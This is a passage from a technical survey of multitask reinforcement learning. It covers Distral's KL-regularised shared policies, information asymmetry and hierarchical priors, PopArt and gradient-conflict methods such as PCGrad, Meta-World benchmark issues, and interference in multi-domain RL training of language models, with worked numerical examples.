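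- Four navigation tasks on maps that change every episode. Depending on the task, the agent collects objects, brings them back to where it started, returns to a goal from different places, or finds its way past doors that open and close at random.
- Eight laser-tag levels, where the agent tags computer-controlled opponents. Some levels have fixed maps and others generate new ones, and some require extra skills such as jumping.

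They ran seven algorithms on each set. Three were versions of A3C without a KL penalty, and four were versions of Distral.

| Algorithm | Networks | α |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | One per task, trained separately | 0 |
| Multitask A3C | One for all tasks | 0 |
| Two-column A3C | A shared column and a column per task | 0 |
| KL, one column | One per task, and one for the shared policy | 1 |
| KL and entropy, one column | One per task, and one for the shared policy | 0.5 |
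| KL, two columns | A shared column and a column per task | 1 |
| KL and entropy, two columns | A shared column and a column per task | 0.5 |

Teh and colleagues tested each algorithm with three values of 1/β (the total weight on regularisation) and three learning rates. They ran each of the nine combinations four times, for 36 runs per algorithm. A run lasted 400 million environment steps per task, or 660 million in laser-tag. The published learning curves show each algorithm at its best setting, which they chose by the area under the curve, a measure that favours fast learning as well as a high final score.

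### The KL penalty with and without an entropy bonus

In the mazes, all four versions of Distral learned faster and reached higher final scores than all three versions of A3C. The Distral versions with only the KL penalty learned faster at first than those with an entropy bonus, but levelled off at lower scores. They also levelled off early in laser-tag. Teh and colleagues attributed this to too little exploration late in training, which fits the objective's tendency to make policies increasingly deterministic at α = 1.

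However, the KL coefficient is α/β, so at a given β, moving from α = 1 to α = 0.5 halves the KL penalty as well as adding an entropy bonus. Some of the higher final score could therefore come from the weaker penalty for diverging from the shared policy. Choosing the best β for each algorithm only partly corrects for this, because the three values tested were roughly a factor of three apart. Teh and colleagues did not tune α, so their results cover only α = 0, 0.5 and 1.

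When Teh and colleagues let the shared policy play the mazes by itself, the ranking changed, and the versions without an entropy bonus did better. They believe the bonus lets the task policies move further from the shared policy, which then summarises them less well. If the shared policy is the intended product, they suggest reducing the entropy bonus or increasing the KL penalty during training, though they did not test this.

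### One column or two

Two-column networks learned faster than one-column networks in the mazes, and the two-column versions of Distral performed best in the navigation tasks. Their shared policies also performed best when used alone, which Teh and colleagues attribute to the shared column learning directly from reward.

Without the KL penalty, sharing a column did not make learning reliable. Two-column A3C and multitask A3C learned well in some maze runs, but in others they failed to learn or got worse after a good start. Teh and colleagues attribute this to interference between tasks, which they did not see with Distral. Two-column A3C is the more informative comparison because its network is divided into columns in the same way as two-column Distral's.

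On the laser-tag levels, by contrast, one-column Distral did better, especially early on, which Teh and colleagues attribute to its ability to learn separate features for each task. The best baseline was ordinary A3C with a separate network for each level. Distral clearly beat multitask A3C but did not significantly beat the separate networks, so sharing through Distral brought no clear gain on these tasks, which were the most varied.

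Using two columns for similar tasks and one for varied tasks is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence comes from three sets of tasks, which also differ in their maps, the skills they require and, for laser-tag, the length of training.

### What "robust" means in these experiments

In *Distral: Robust Multitask Reinforcement Learning*, Teh and colleagues compared robustness by sorting the final scores of each algorithm's 36 runs from best to worst. An algorithm counts as more robust if a larger share of its runs finish with high scores across different settings and random seeds. In the mazes, the two-column version of Distral with both KL and entropy terms did best on this measure.

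This matters because a bad setting can waste hundreds of millions of steps. The range was fairly narrow, though, with 1/β varying tenfold and learning rates fourfold.

Robustness in this sense is scored on the tasks on which the agents trained, so it doesn't measure how a finished policy behaves under changed conditions. Even the navigation maps, which kept changing, came from the same generators throughout. An algorithm could do well in all 36 runs and still produce agents that get lost in a new kind of maze, or that navigate it well while pursuing the wrong goal.

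### Hiding information from the shared policy

In Distral, the shared policy receives every input except the task label. Galashov and colleagues extended the idea by withholding other inputs, such as the position of a target or the view from a camera. They use the term "information asymmetry" for the difference in inputs.

The shared policy averages over any input it doesn't receive, just as it averages over tasks in Distral. For example, a walking robot moves its legs in much the same way whether its target is to the north or the south. A shared policy that receives the joint angles but not the target therefore learns the leg movements for walking, but not which direction to walk.

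In the corridor example, suppose the goal is equally often to the left and to the right, and the agent moves towards it with probability 0.9. A shared policy that does not receive the goal's position moves each way half the time, so KL(π‖π₀) is 0.37 wherever the goal is. This is also the mutual information between the goal and the action, which measures how much an observer could learn about the goal from seeing one move. Galashov and colleagues prove that the average KL penalty is never smaller than the mutual information between the action and the inputs hidden from the shared policy. The agent is therefore penalised for letting hidden information affect its behaviour, and does best to use that information only when it earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

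The experiments tested the idea on three simulated bodies: a jumping ball with 3 motors, a four-legged walker with 8 and a humanoid with 21. The tasks included reaching targets, pushing a box to a target and collecting apples in a maze. The shared policy received the body's state alone, the body's state with part of the task information, or the body's state with all of it. The baseline used an ordinary entropy bonus.

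Limiting the shared policy's inputs considerably sped up learning for the walker and the humanoid on tasks with sparse rewards, where the agent earns nothing until it reaches a target. Information about the body alone usually worked best, though in a few cases it helped to add more, such as the box's position when the task was to push it. A shared policy made little or no difference with the simple ball, or with rewards that steadily guided the agent. Galashov and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards already give a strong learning signal, and that a simple body has little common behaviour to capture. They measured speed by the number of steps the learner processed, including replayed ones, so the speedups do not translate directly into less experience in the environment.

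The KL divergence also showed when the walker departed from its default behaviour. It was low while the walker moved between targets and spiked near each target, where the walker had to stop and turn.

A further test isolated the effect of hiding inputs. Penalising departure from an older copy of the agent's own policy improved on the baseline, but using a shared policy that received only information about the agent's body did better still. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't come simply from slowing down changes to the policy.

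Galashov and colleagues also used DMLab-30, a collection of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, with 648 possible actions instead of the small hand-picked set that researchers normally use. One of their shared policies had no inputs, so it could learn only how often each action is useful on average. It still performed surprisingly well and beat the usual entropy bonus, which treats all 648 actions as equally good by default. It learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%, and favoured turning right, which may help an agent follow walls through an unfamiliar maze. With the hand-picked actions, which already favour forward movement, learning a shared policy brought no gain.

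In a transfer test, shared policies trained on simpler tasks all sped up learning when the walker had to push a box to one target and then go to another. A shared policy from box-pushing helped more than one from walking to targets, and one that also received the box's position helped most. The training task determines which habits the shared policy carries over, and these can include a proxy goal if the hidden goals usually lie in the same direction.

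A complexity penalty can also keep a shared policy general, without hiding inputs from it. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) gives both policies the same inputs but penalises the shared one for complexity. The shared policy can then use any input whose benefit outweighs the added complexity.

### Shared policies with two levels

Policies for continuous movements commonly output a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak. This fits poorly when different tasks require different movements in the same situation. Suppose one task requires a turn of +1 and another a turn of −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best single Gaussian for both is centred at zero, so its most likely action is to go straight ahead, which is wrong for both tasks. The KL divergence from either task policy to this shared policy is 2.31, compared with 0.69 if the shared policy could have two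 peaks.

*Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by splitting each policy into two levels. The high-level policy receives the task and outputs a set of numbers, z, which acts as an abstract command. The low-level policy turns z into movements. It receives the state of the body, and sometimes the positions of boxes, but not the task. Averaging over possible commands gives a shared policy whose distribution over actions can have several peaks.

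The exact KL divergence between two such policies is hard to compute, so they penalise an upper bound:

KL(actions) ≤ KL(commands) + average KL(actions, given the command)

If the task policy and the shared policy have the same low-level part, the last term is zero and the penalty applies only to the commands.

Tirumala and colleagues compared this two-level design with a single-level shared policy that they call the "DISTRAL prior". Both received the same inputs, so the comparison tests the structure of the policy rather than reproducing the original Distral algorithm. The two-level version learned at least as fast, and its advantage grew on harder tasks, such as moving two boxes to two targets. When they reused the shared policies on a new box-pushing task, the agent could solve it while staying much closer to the shared policy with two levels (a KL divergence of 2.64) than with one (11.35).

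The two levels also let behaviour transfer between bodies. Tirumala and colleagues took the high-level policy from a simulated ant with 8 motors and trained a new low-level policy for a four-legged body with 12 motors. Reusing the high-level policy together with its KL penalty worked better than training from scratch.

Keeping the old low-level policy fixed can prevent an agent from learning a new skill. In one test, an ant that had learned to walk to targets then had to jump across a gap. It learned this reliably only when its low-level policy could differ from the shared one. Reusing the low-level policy unchanged saves parameters and speeds up learning only when the old movements are enough for the new task.

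### How much history to provide

A shared policy can receive past observations and actions as well as the current observation. *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues, 2022) studied how much of this history is useful. In one environment, an agent had to visit corridors in a given order. In the other, a robot arm had to stack blocks with lighter ones on top of heavier ones.

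The researchers first recorded a scripted expert visiting two corridors or stacking two blocks, and trained a two-level policy to imitate it. They then trained several high-level shared policies to copy that policy, each using different inputs. They froze these and the low-level policy, then trained a new high-level policy on the tasks in the table. Since every shared policy had copied the same behaviour, differences in the results come from the inputs. The scores are average returns over seven random seeds.

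| Input to the high-level shared policy | Two corridors (expert: 1) | Four corridors (expert: 8) | Four blocks (expert: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned shared policy | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 |
| Current observation | 0.00 | 2.96 | 2.05 |
| One step of history | 0.80 | 6.33 | 3.13 |
| Ten steps | 0.25 | 4.12 | 1.25 |
| Twenty steps | 0.15 | 3.79 | 1.10 |
| Twenty steps with a learned mask | 0.92 | 7.03 | 3.36 |

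One step of history worked far better than none, and far better than ten or twenty. Salter and colleagues explain this with two theorems. With more inputs, a shared policy can imitate the task policy more closely. In the corridors, the remaining KL divergence fell from 0.81 with the current observation to 0.11 with twenty steps. But more inputs also make the situations in the new task differ more from those in training. For example, if an agent has only visited two corridors in training, a history of visiting three is new to it.

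The last row of the table shows their own method, which starts with twenty steps and learns a weight between zero and one for each input. A penalty encourages the weights to concentrate on a few inputs. Most of the weight ended up on recent actions. This resembles the two-room maze, where the shared policy needed only the previous action to determine which way to continue.

Salter and colleagues also replaced the two-level shared policy with a single-level one, keeping the penalty on actions in both cases. The return on two corridors fell from 0.75 to 0.06, and the agent often stood still where corridors met. Moving the penalty from actions to abstract commands raised the return only from 0.75 to 0.80. This suggests that two levels helped here mainly by letting the policy represent several options at a junction.

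The tasks in this study were learned one after another. When tasks are trained together, as in Distral, the shared policy keeps adjusting as behaviour changes, and Salter and colleagues expect the problem to be milder. A long history is mainly a risk for anyone who plans to freeze a shared policy and reuse it.

### Actions that the shared policy has almost ruled out

Neural networks rarely give an action exactly zero probability, so the KL penalty is rarely infinite, but a tiny probability can still make it very large. Researchers call this a support problem because a policy's support is the set of actions it might take.

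Suppose a task requires a jump, and the shared policy jumps once in a thousand decisions. If the task policy jumps with probability 0.9, its KL divergence from the shared policy is 5.9. With c_KL = 0.1, the penalty is 0.59 per step, more than half the reward for reaching the goal in the two-room maze. If the shared policy jumps once in a million decisions, the penalty is 1.21 and exceeds the reward.

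Lowering α helps the task policy jump more often. With two actions and β = 5, a jump must be worth 1.38 more than the alternative before the best task policy jumps at least half the time at α = 1, but only 0.69 more at α = 0.5. The effect on exploration is larger. Before the agent has learned what a jump is worth, its best policy jumps in one of every thousand decisions at α = 1 and about one in every 33 at α = 0.5.

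With continuous actions, the KL penalty can become very large if the shared policy is too narrow. If two Gaussian policies have the same variance and their means differ by 0.1, the KL divergence between them is 0.5 when the variance is 0.01 and 5 when it is 0.001. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this with a fixed reference policy that was fairly good on average, reaching 60% of the best performance. As its variance shrank towards zero, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, training became unstable and returns fell. A minimum variance, or a minimum probability for each action, is a simple safeguard.

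Another response is to replace the KL divergence with a distance from optimal transport. This distance is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If one policy always steers 10 degrees to the left and another always steers 11, the KL divergence between them is infinite, but the transport distance is one degree. *Wasserstein Formulation of Reinforcement Learning. An Optimal Transport Perspective on Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that such a distance remains informative when two distributions have no actions in common. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several ways to use transport distances to keep policies close together.

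In *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization*, Le and Ta applied the idea to multitask learning. Their method has no shared policy. After each round of episodes, it randomly pairs each task with another and compares the states and actions in the two episodes. The agent then receives a small bonus, at most 0.1, for visiting states and taking actions close to those in the other task. This limit also means that no action can be penalised without bound.

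Le and Ta compared their transport method with Distral and with separate training on three grid worlds, using six random seeds. In a long zigzag corridor that every task had to cross, Distral had the highest average return at 4.4, compared with 3.6 for the transport method and 1.5 for separate training. The best possible return was 6.4. In a maze where the tasks partly conflicted, both sharing methods averaged 0.1 and separate training averaged −0.7, all far below the maximum of 7.3.

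The third world had two unconnected mazes, and the agent could start in the one that didn't contain its goal. The transport method averaged −3.0, Distral −4.6 and separate training −7.6; the maximum was −2.2. Sharing still seemed to help, even though the tasks had little in common besides the need to avoid walls. But results varied widely between seeds in all three worlds, so these differences are suggestive at best.

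Transport also needs a sensible measure of distance. Le and Ta used the straight-line distance between coordinates, so two squares on opposite sides of a wall count as neighbours even if the route between them is long. Actions such as "jump" and "fire" may have no natural distance between them. Transport can also take a lot of computation. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with transport when training language models, and uses an approximation because exact calculation quickly becomes intractable as the number of possible outputs grows.

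### Learned reference policies in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers cite Distral as background rather than comparing their methods with it. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as earlier work on sharing between tasks, and uses KL penalties to coordinate two policies within a single task. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) compares its method with six published methods on ten robot tasks, but not with Distral. The A3C experiments therefore give little idea of how Distral would rank against current methods.

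*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) also combines information asymmetry with joint training, but its final product is the policy with fewer inputs. It trains a language model both as a teacher, which receives hints taken from a stronger model's successful attempts at the task, and as a student, which works without them. The teacher is trained to maximise reward, with a KL penalty for departing from the student, while the student learns from the teacher's attempts. In early experiments, training the teacher before the student worked less well than training them together. Penaloza and colleagues also found that, even with useful hints, a teacher is hard to learn from if its behaviour moves too far from the student's.

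*Where Should Action Generation Begin?* (2026) supports the earlier finding that a default policy needs little more than the state of the body. It studies robot policies that learn from demonstrations and generate movements by gradually refining random noise. Replacing the noise with a learned starting distribution, based only on the robot's body state, raised average success on 15 simulated tasks from 56.1% to 81.6%. Adding visual information to the distribution made the results worse. The method uses neither reward nor a KL penalty between policies, so the results support the choice of inputs rather than Distral as a whole.

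It is less clear which direction of the KL divergence works best. Galashov and colleagues saw no significant difference when they reversed it in the penalty on the agent. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) compared both directions for fitting a learned reference policy on 14 humanoid tasks. With the forward direction, which Distral uses to fit its shared policy, agents found solutions faster on some tasks but did worse on others that required precision, such as balancing.

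The table lists settings to try first when training goes wrong. Several causes can produce the same symptom, so a listed setting may not fix the problem.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Setting to change |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise quickly, then level off early | Too little exploration | Add an entropy bonus, which lowers α |
| Varied tasks learn more slowly than they do separately | The shared column forces common features on them | Use one column per policy, or train separately |
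| The shared policy speeds up nothing | It receives enough information to copy the agent, or rewards are already frequent | Hide goal information, or drop the shared policy |
| A frozen shared policy fails on a new task | Its inputs look different there | Shorten the history or learn a mask |
| The agent hesitates where several routes are possible | The shared policy has only one peak | Use a two-level policy |
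| The KL penalty spikes and training becomes unstable | The shared policy has almost ruled out a necessary action | Set a minimum probability or variance, lower α, or try optimal transport |

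## Training one network on every task: interference and scale

Distral needs either a network for each task or a shared column with a task-specific column beside it. A simpler design trains one network on every task and gives it a label for the current task along with its observation. The label is usually a row of numbers, one per task, with a 1 for the current task and 0 everywhere else. Some versions also give each task its own output section. The label matters most when tasks look alike but reward different things, as in the two-room maze, where the agent can't infer the goal's position from the walls.

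A single network has no separate shared policy to tune, and whatever it learns on one task is available to all the others. But tasks can also interfere with each other. In the early multitask DQNs, tasks with large rewards dominated training, and the gradients of different tasks conflicted. Distral avoids much of this interference by linking tasks through their action probabilities. Most later work has kept the single network and tried to reduce the interference.

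### Tasks with large rewards

A policy gradient update is proportional to the gap between the return the agent received and the return it predicted. If one game's returns are in the thousands and another's are in single digits, the first produces updates about a thousand times as large, and the network mostly learns that game.

Early Atari agents clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) points out that this changes the objective, because the agent then maximises how often it scores rather than how much. Clipping also leaves returns unequal across games, since a game that gives a reward every second still has far larger returns than one that gives a reward every minute. Returns also grow as the agent improves, so no scaling chosen in advance can be right throughout training.

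PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each task. The network predicts a normalised return n, which corresponds to an actual return of σn + μ, and the policy update uses (G − μ)/σ − n, where G is the return received. Changing μ or σ would change the return that a given output represents, so PopArt adjusts the last layer at each change to keep the predicted returns the same. If the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, an output of 1.5 represents a return of 115. If the mean then changes to 120 and the standard deviation to 20, the adjusted layer outputs −0.25, which still represents 115.

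Hessel and colleagues trained one network on 57 Atari games, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human player 100%. With clipped rewards, PopArt raised the median score from 59.7% to 110.7%. With the games' original rewards, the same agent scored 0.3% without PopArt and 107.0% with it, so differences in reward scale alone were enough to stop it learning most of the games. PopArt also raised the mean score on 30 DeepMind Lab tasks from 60.6% to 73.5%. Only the value estimates used a task label, so the policy had to infer the game from the screen.

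### Conflicting gradients

Normalisation makes gradients more alike in size but does nothing about their direction. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two gradients as conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative:

cos φ = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖) < 0

The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A negative value means a small step along one task's gradient makes the other task worse.

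For example, a network with two parameters might have return gradients g₁ = (2, 0) on task 1 and g₂ = (−1, 1) on task 2. Their dot product is −2 and their cosine is −0.71, so they conflict. Ordinary training adds them to get the direction d = (1, 1). To first order, a small step along d improves task *i* in proportion to g_i · d. This is 2 for task 1 and −1 + 1 = 0 for task 2, so only task 1 improves.

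The method of Yu and colleagues, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − [(g₁ · g₂)/‖g₂‖²] g₂ = (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1)

g₂′ = g₂ − [(g₂ · g₁)/‖g₁‖²] g₁ = (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The sum is now (1, 2), which improves task 1 by 2, as before, and task 2 by 1. The total improvement is larger only because the new update is 1.58 times as long as the old one. If it is shortened to the old length, it becomes (0.63, 1.26), which improves task 1 by 1.26 and task 2 by 0.63. Compared with the old update, task 2 improves more but task 1 improves less, and the total falls from 2 to 1.90. The total has to fall because, for a given length, no direction improves it faster than the plain sum. A fair comparison between the two methods must therefore control the step size.

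If task 1's rewards are five times as large, g₁ becomes (10, 0) and the plain sum is (9, 1), which makes task 2 worse by 8. Normalising the rewards would restore g₁ to (2, 0), which ends the harm but still leaves task 2 with no progress. Projection gives (5, 6), which this time is shorter than the plain sum. It improves task 2 by 1 and cuts task 1's improvement from 90 to 50.

Yu and colleagues regard conflict alone as harmless, since the average gradient still points towards better average performance. They expect harm when conflict coincides with a large difference in gradient size and with high curvature, meaning that the gradient changes quickly along the step. The dominant task then gains less than the gradients imply, and the other task loses more. They prove that a single projected step can beat an ordinary one under these conditions. The conditions also imply that the projected update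 is shorter than the plain sum, so the proof could cover the example with (10, 0) but not the one with (2, 0).

Using PCGrad's gradient direction with the ordinary gradient length did worse than full PCGrad, and using its length with the ordinary direction did much worse still. Most, but not all, of the benefit therefore came from the direction.

With more than two tasks, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that the method has no clear objective at each step, and that its reliance on random ordering suggests that removing the conflicting part is not always right. It proposes CAGrad, which looks for the update that most helps the worst-off task while staying within a set distance of the average gradient. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (Hassanpour, Janjua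 and colleagues, 2025) proposes ConicGrad, which limits the angle between the update and the average gradient rather than the distance between them. ConicGrad then rescales the update to the average gradient's length, which removes the difference in step size that complicates the PCGrad example.

### Meta-World: special architectures or more parameters

Most tests of these methods use Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening drawers, pressing buttons and moving objects. MT10 uses ten of the tasks, and MT50 uses all 50. Both test agents on the same tasks they trained on, so the scores measure how well one network learns many tasks at once, not how well it transfers to held-out ones.

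The usual algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy (the actor) and an estimate of action values (the critic). Yu and colleagues reported that a single SAC network learned fewer than half the tasks in either MT10 or MT50. With PCGrad, it learned all ten tasks in MT10 and about 70% of those in MT50. Separate networks eventually did as well, but needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50.

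Other researchers changed the network's architecture. Soft Modularization routes each task through its own mixture of modules. PaCo builds each task's parameters from a shared set, and MOORE combines several expert sub-networks and constrains them to learn different representations. In the papers that introduced them, these designs often had more parameters than the baselines.

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) tested whether size alone explained the improvement. They widened an ordinary network with three hidden layers until it had about as many parameters as each special design. Over ten random seeds, the plain network matched or beat Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE on both MT10 and MT50. Widening it further improved performance, with diminishing returns. The comparison left out the extra training losses that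 Soft Modularization and PaCo normally use, so it tests the architectures and not the complete methods.

The extra size mattered more for the critic than for the actor. Starting from a width of 1,024 for both, the researchers could shrink the actor to 400 or even 200 with little loss in performance, but shrinking the critic hurt performance badly. A likely reason is that the critic has to estimate returns for every task.

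Larger networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. A common symptom is dormant neurons, units whose output stays close to zero. On MT10, wider networks had more of them, up to the widest at 4,096 units per layer. On MT50, there were almost none at any size. McLean and colleagues suggest that part of a large network goes unused when there are few tasks, and that adding tasks brings those units into use. Success on MT10 still kept rising with width, so dormancy was not a good guide to scores.

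None of this tests gradient projection directly, so they cite a 2022 study by Kurin and colleagues that found projection methods do not significantly outperform a well-regularised ordinary baseline.

### Two versions of the same benchmark

Many published rankings on Meta-World are unreliable because researchers copied scores from older papers into tables of new results, although the agents had trained on different rewards. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's original reward functions (V1) were replaced with new ones (V2) without documentation. In the task of picking up an object and placing it at a goal, V1 rewards reach about 1,200 per step, while V2 rewards run from 0 to 10 in every task.

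The table gives the MT10 success rates listed in a 2024 paper on MOORE, followed by those McLean and colleagues measured with each version of the rewards.

| Method | Published | V1 rewards | V2 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

On the same rewards, Soft Modularization scores higher than MOORE, by 10 points on V1 and by less than 2 on V2. MOORE's published score is 17 points higher than Soft Modularization's because MOORE was scored on V2 and Soft Modularization on V1.

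Every multitask method did better on V2, which fits Hessel and colleagues' argument about scale. With the network held fixed, success fell as the number of tasks grew from 10 to 25 to 50. Training on more tasks may keep neurons active, but the tasks still compete for the network's capacity.

McLean and colleagues could not reproduce PCGrad's original scores, probably because Yu and colleagues used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available. Even so, PCGrad and Soft Modularization were the best methods in McLean and colleagues' runs. On MT50, their lead over the other methods was much smaller with V2 rewards than with V1. This is consistent with conflicting gradients doing the most harm when they also differ greatly in size. Uneven rewards may therefore cause much of the harm that researchers have attributed to conflict.

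### Eight Atari games in one world model

Meta-World is a mild test of interference because its tasks share one robot arm and one observation format, and the agent receives exact object positions and frequent rewards. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a single network on eight Atari games with very different screens and rules. Their agent, UniZero, plans ahead using a learned world model, which predicts the results of actions.

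The shared network quickly mastered simple games such as Pong. On Seaquest and Chopper Command, it improved at first, then collapsed as the share of dormant neurons rose sharply and the network's internal values grew out of control. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to easy games dominating the gradients and to games overwriting each other's features. The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the dormant neurons could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

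Giving the network the identity of each game sped up early learning on the simple games but did little for the hard ones, and the dormant neurons remained. The most effective change was a mixture of experts, which sends each input through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so different games can use different parameters. The resulting model, ScaleZero, performed about as well as separate agents across 26 Atari games, 18 simulated control tasks and 4 text games. Adding experts also adds parameters, so some of the improvement may come from the model's larger size.

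The result seems to conflict with the claim that plain networks only need to be wider, probably because some sets of tasks have more in common than others. Width was enough for 50 tasks with one robot arm, but there is no comparable evidence that it would be enough for games that look and behave nothing alike.

### Uneven gradients in language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on several domains at once, such as mathematics, code and conversation. The prompt serves as the task label. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, the model writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This puts rewards from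 different domains on a common scale, much as PopArt does for games.

Sampling equally from each task does not make the gradients equal. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, sampled this way when training Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. On the 7B model, the squared length of the gradient for code was up to 15 times that for competition mathematics. Within a set of mathematical tasks, the squared length for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others, which means the gradient was up to about 5.7 times as long.

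Arithmetic had large gradients but improved least in the second half of training, so large gradients did not mark the tasks with most to gain. Wu and colleagues also tried training more on tasks with larger gradients, which lowered the average score in five of six comparisons. Neither the rewards, the size of the advantages, nor the length of prompts and answers explained the differences between tasks.

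### Forgetting and rigidity

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared training Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on chat and mathematics in sequence with training them on both at once. The models earned a reward for a correct final answer in mathematics, while a separate reward model scored their chat responses. Training made two passes through the data for each domain.

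Training in sequence caused two problems. The first was forgetting: training Qwen on mathematics after chat sharply lowered its chat score, while the opposite order lowered its mathematics score less. The second, which Cai and colleagues call rigidity, is that earlier training limits what the model can learn next. Qwen scored 9.6 points lower on chat when it was trained on mathematics first than when it was trained only on chat. Training on chat first lowered its mathematics score by only 1.3 points compared with training on mathematics alone.

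They attribute the difference to entropy. Training on mathematics made Qwen's outputs less varied, so it explored less when chat training began, while chat training had the opposite effect. They therefore recommend starting with the domain that keeps entropy high, but their Llama results do not support this as a general rule. Llama averaged 21.5 across all benchmarks when chat came first and 27.9 when mathematics came first.

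Mixing the domains in each batch did not solve the problem. Even when the mix was 90% mathematics, Qwen scored lower on mathematics than a model trained only on that domain, and the gradients of the two domains often conflicted.

Cai and colleagues' remedy is to apply PCGrad separately to each module of the network, such as the attention block in one layer. Ordinary PCGrad uses a single cosine for the whole network, which can miss conflicts within modules. If the dot product of two tasks' gradients is +3 in one module and −2 in another, the total is +1, and ordinary PCGrad changes nothing. If the second product is −4 instead, the total is −1, and ordinary PCGrad alters the gradients in both modules, even though the tasks agree in the first.

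| Training method | Qwen-2.5-7B, overall average | Llama-3.1-8B, overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then chat | 39.7 | 27.9 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 42.0 | 21.5 |
| Mixed batches | 40.4 | 25.9 |
| Mixed, PCGrad on the whole network | 44.2 | 30.1 |
| Mixed, PCGrad on each module | 44.9 | 30.2 |

Projection improved both models by more than four points. Of that gain, only 0.7 points on Qwen and 0.1 on Llama came from applying it module by module. Working module by module helped more when Cai and colleagues added a third domain, instruction following, where it raised Llama's average from 30.3 to 32.6.

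### Does reinforcement learning interfere less than supervised fine-tuning?

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (August 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues reached a far more favourable conclusion about training in sequence. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and trained it on mathematics, science, logic and code.

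| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Fine-tuning, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Fine-tuning, in sequence | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, in sequence | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Performance fell by an average of 23.1% across the four domains after sequential fine-tuning and rose by an average of 24.9% after sequential reinforcement learning. The collapse in logic accounts for most of the drop. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, losing 11.7 points on average with sequential fine-tuning and gaining 7.5 with reinforcement learning.

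Zhu and colleagues begin their explanation with the advantages in GRPO, which add up to zero within each group of answers. Suppose the model writes a right answer with advantage +1 and a wrong one with advantage −1, and the gradients that would make them more likely are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Weighting each gradient by its advantage and averaging gives (0, 1), because the large component common to both cancels. Fine-tuning on the right answer would apply the full gradient, (10, 1). The GRPO update depends only on how the model's own answers differ, and Zhu and colleagues use this to derive an upper bound on the product of two tasks' gradients.

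A small product doesn't rule out conflict, though, because two short gradients can have a small product even if they point in opposite directions. The measurements are more persuasive. The total change in parameters was over a hundred times smaller with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning, and the cosine between changes from different tasks was about 0.00001, compared with 0.1 or more for fine-tuning. Adding together the changes from four separately trained models kept 94% of their performance with reinforcement learning and 65% with fine-tuning.

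These findings are hard to reconcile with the forgetting that Cai and colleagues observed, also under reinforcement learning. The choice of domains may explain much of the difference. All four of Zhu and colleagues' domains reward correct answers to reasoning problems, and their model could already reason at length. Chat rewards a different style of answer, and Cai and colleagues found that training on it moves entropy in the opposite direction. Reinforcement learning may well cause less interference than fine-tuning on the same tasks, but still cause a good deal when the tasks call for different behaviour.

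### Interference between consecutive updates

Updates can undo each other even when their gradients are almost perpendicular. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Step, One Lead* that the usual cosine similarity measure misses this because it compares two gradients at the same point in training, whereas real updates happen one after another.

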